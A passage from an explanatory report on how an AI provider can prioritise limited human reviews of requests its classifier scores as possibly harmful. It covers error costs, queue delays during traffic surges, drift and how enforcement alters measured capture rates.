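value of a review = min(p, 1 − p)

Uncertainty about whether a request is harmful is highest when its probability of being harmful, p, is 0.5. A request with a 95% chance of being harmful is a poor use of a review if the system has already blocked it, because the block has only a 5% chance of being wrong. If the system has done nothing, the same request is one of the best to review.

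On the campaign day from the section on review budgets, about 80% of the 500 requests graded high are harmful, as are about 70% of the 1,139 graded medium. If the system acts on a request only after review, reviewers with a budget of 500 reviews would find 400 harmful requests in the high grade or about 351 in the medium grade. If the system blocks both grades automatically, they would correct 100 wrongful blocks in the high grade or about 149 in the medium grade. The provider should start with the high grade in the first case and the medium grade in the second.

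When harm is rare, reviewing the highest-scored requests first and reviewing those nearest to 50% first select nearly the same requests. With the middle of the three classifiers with an AUC of 0.99, only about 17 requests a day have a probability of harm above 50%. Below 50%, both rules put requests with higher probabilities first. The 500 requests nearest to 50% are therefore the 500 highest-scored ones, except that they leave out about one that is almost certainly harmful.

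The rule of 0.5 also assumes both errors are equally bad. If a missed harmful request is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, the system should block anything with a probability above 1%, and the most valuable request to review is one at 1%, near rank 1,200. Muric and Minton note that if the goal is a high F1, the boundary moves to half of the best F1 the system can achieve. Their framework assumes perfect reviewers, and their only test on real scores used a record-matching system and had no correct labels to check the results against.

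A provider that blocks some requests automatically needs reviewers to read both doubtful blocks, to protect legitimate users, and the highest-scored requests it allowed, to find harm. It should measure the capture rate of the second queue against only the harmful requests it allowed, since counting the blocked ones would make the rate look too low.

### When traffic changes

Even a well-designed queue can fail during a surge. With a fixed budget of k reviews, reviewers can find at most min(k, P) of the P harmful requests, and delays before review can reduce that number further.

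*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulated this problem for Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. Banks can hold a suspicious payment for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. If no analyst has decided by then, the payment goes through and the bank can't reverse it. With one fixed rule for flagging payments, 52% of alerts expired before a decision. Scheduling analysts for the times when alerts arrived cut this to 2% without adding analyst hours.

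The best rule also depended on team size. A fixed rule that combined review with automatic blocking initially did better than one that adjusted to queue length, but the advantage disappeared when Zeimarani and colleagues halved the team. A provider should therefore test its rules with fewer staff and more harmful traffic than it expects. A curve drawn from daily totals can't show whether reviewers reached each request in time.

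Slower changes are easier to overlook. Wu tracked which features most influenced a fraud model's scores over 21 months of simulated card payments. On a scale where 0 means no change, the mix of features shifted from month to month by an average of 0.057 for fraudulent payments, but only 0.012 for all payments. A provider that monitors its traffic as a whole could miss a change in the tiny harmful part. Wu recommends also checking the cases that analysts review.

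Enforcement changes the traffic. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) reports in its title that some of this change is an improvement. Other users may leave or continue in ways the classifier detects less often. In either case, a capture-rate curve measured before enforcement no longer describes the current traffic.

The capture rate can fall after enforcement even when reviewers miss fewer harmful requests. In the earlier example, the classifier catches 90% of 50 blatant requests and 8% of 50 subtle ones, so reviewers see 49 and miss 51. If bans then stop half of the blatant requests, 75 harmful requests remain, and reviewers see about 26 or 27 of them. With the same classifier, the capture rate falls from 49% to 35%, while the number missed falls from 51 to about 48 or 49. The provider should date every curve, redraw it from recent labels, and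 report the number of harmful requests missed as well as the share captured.
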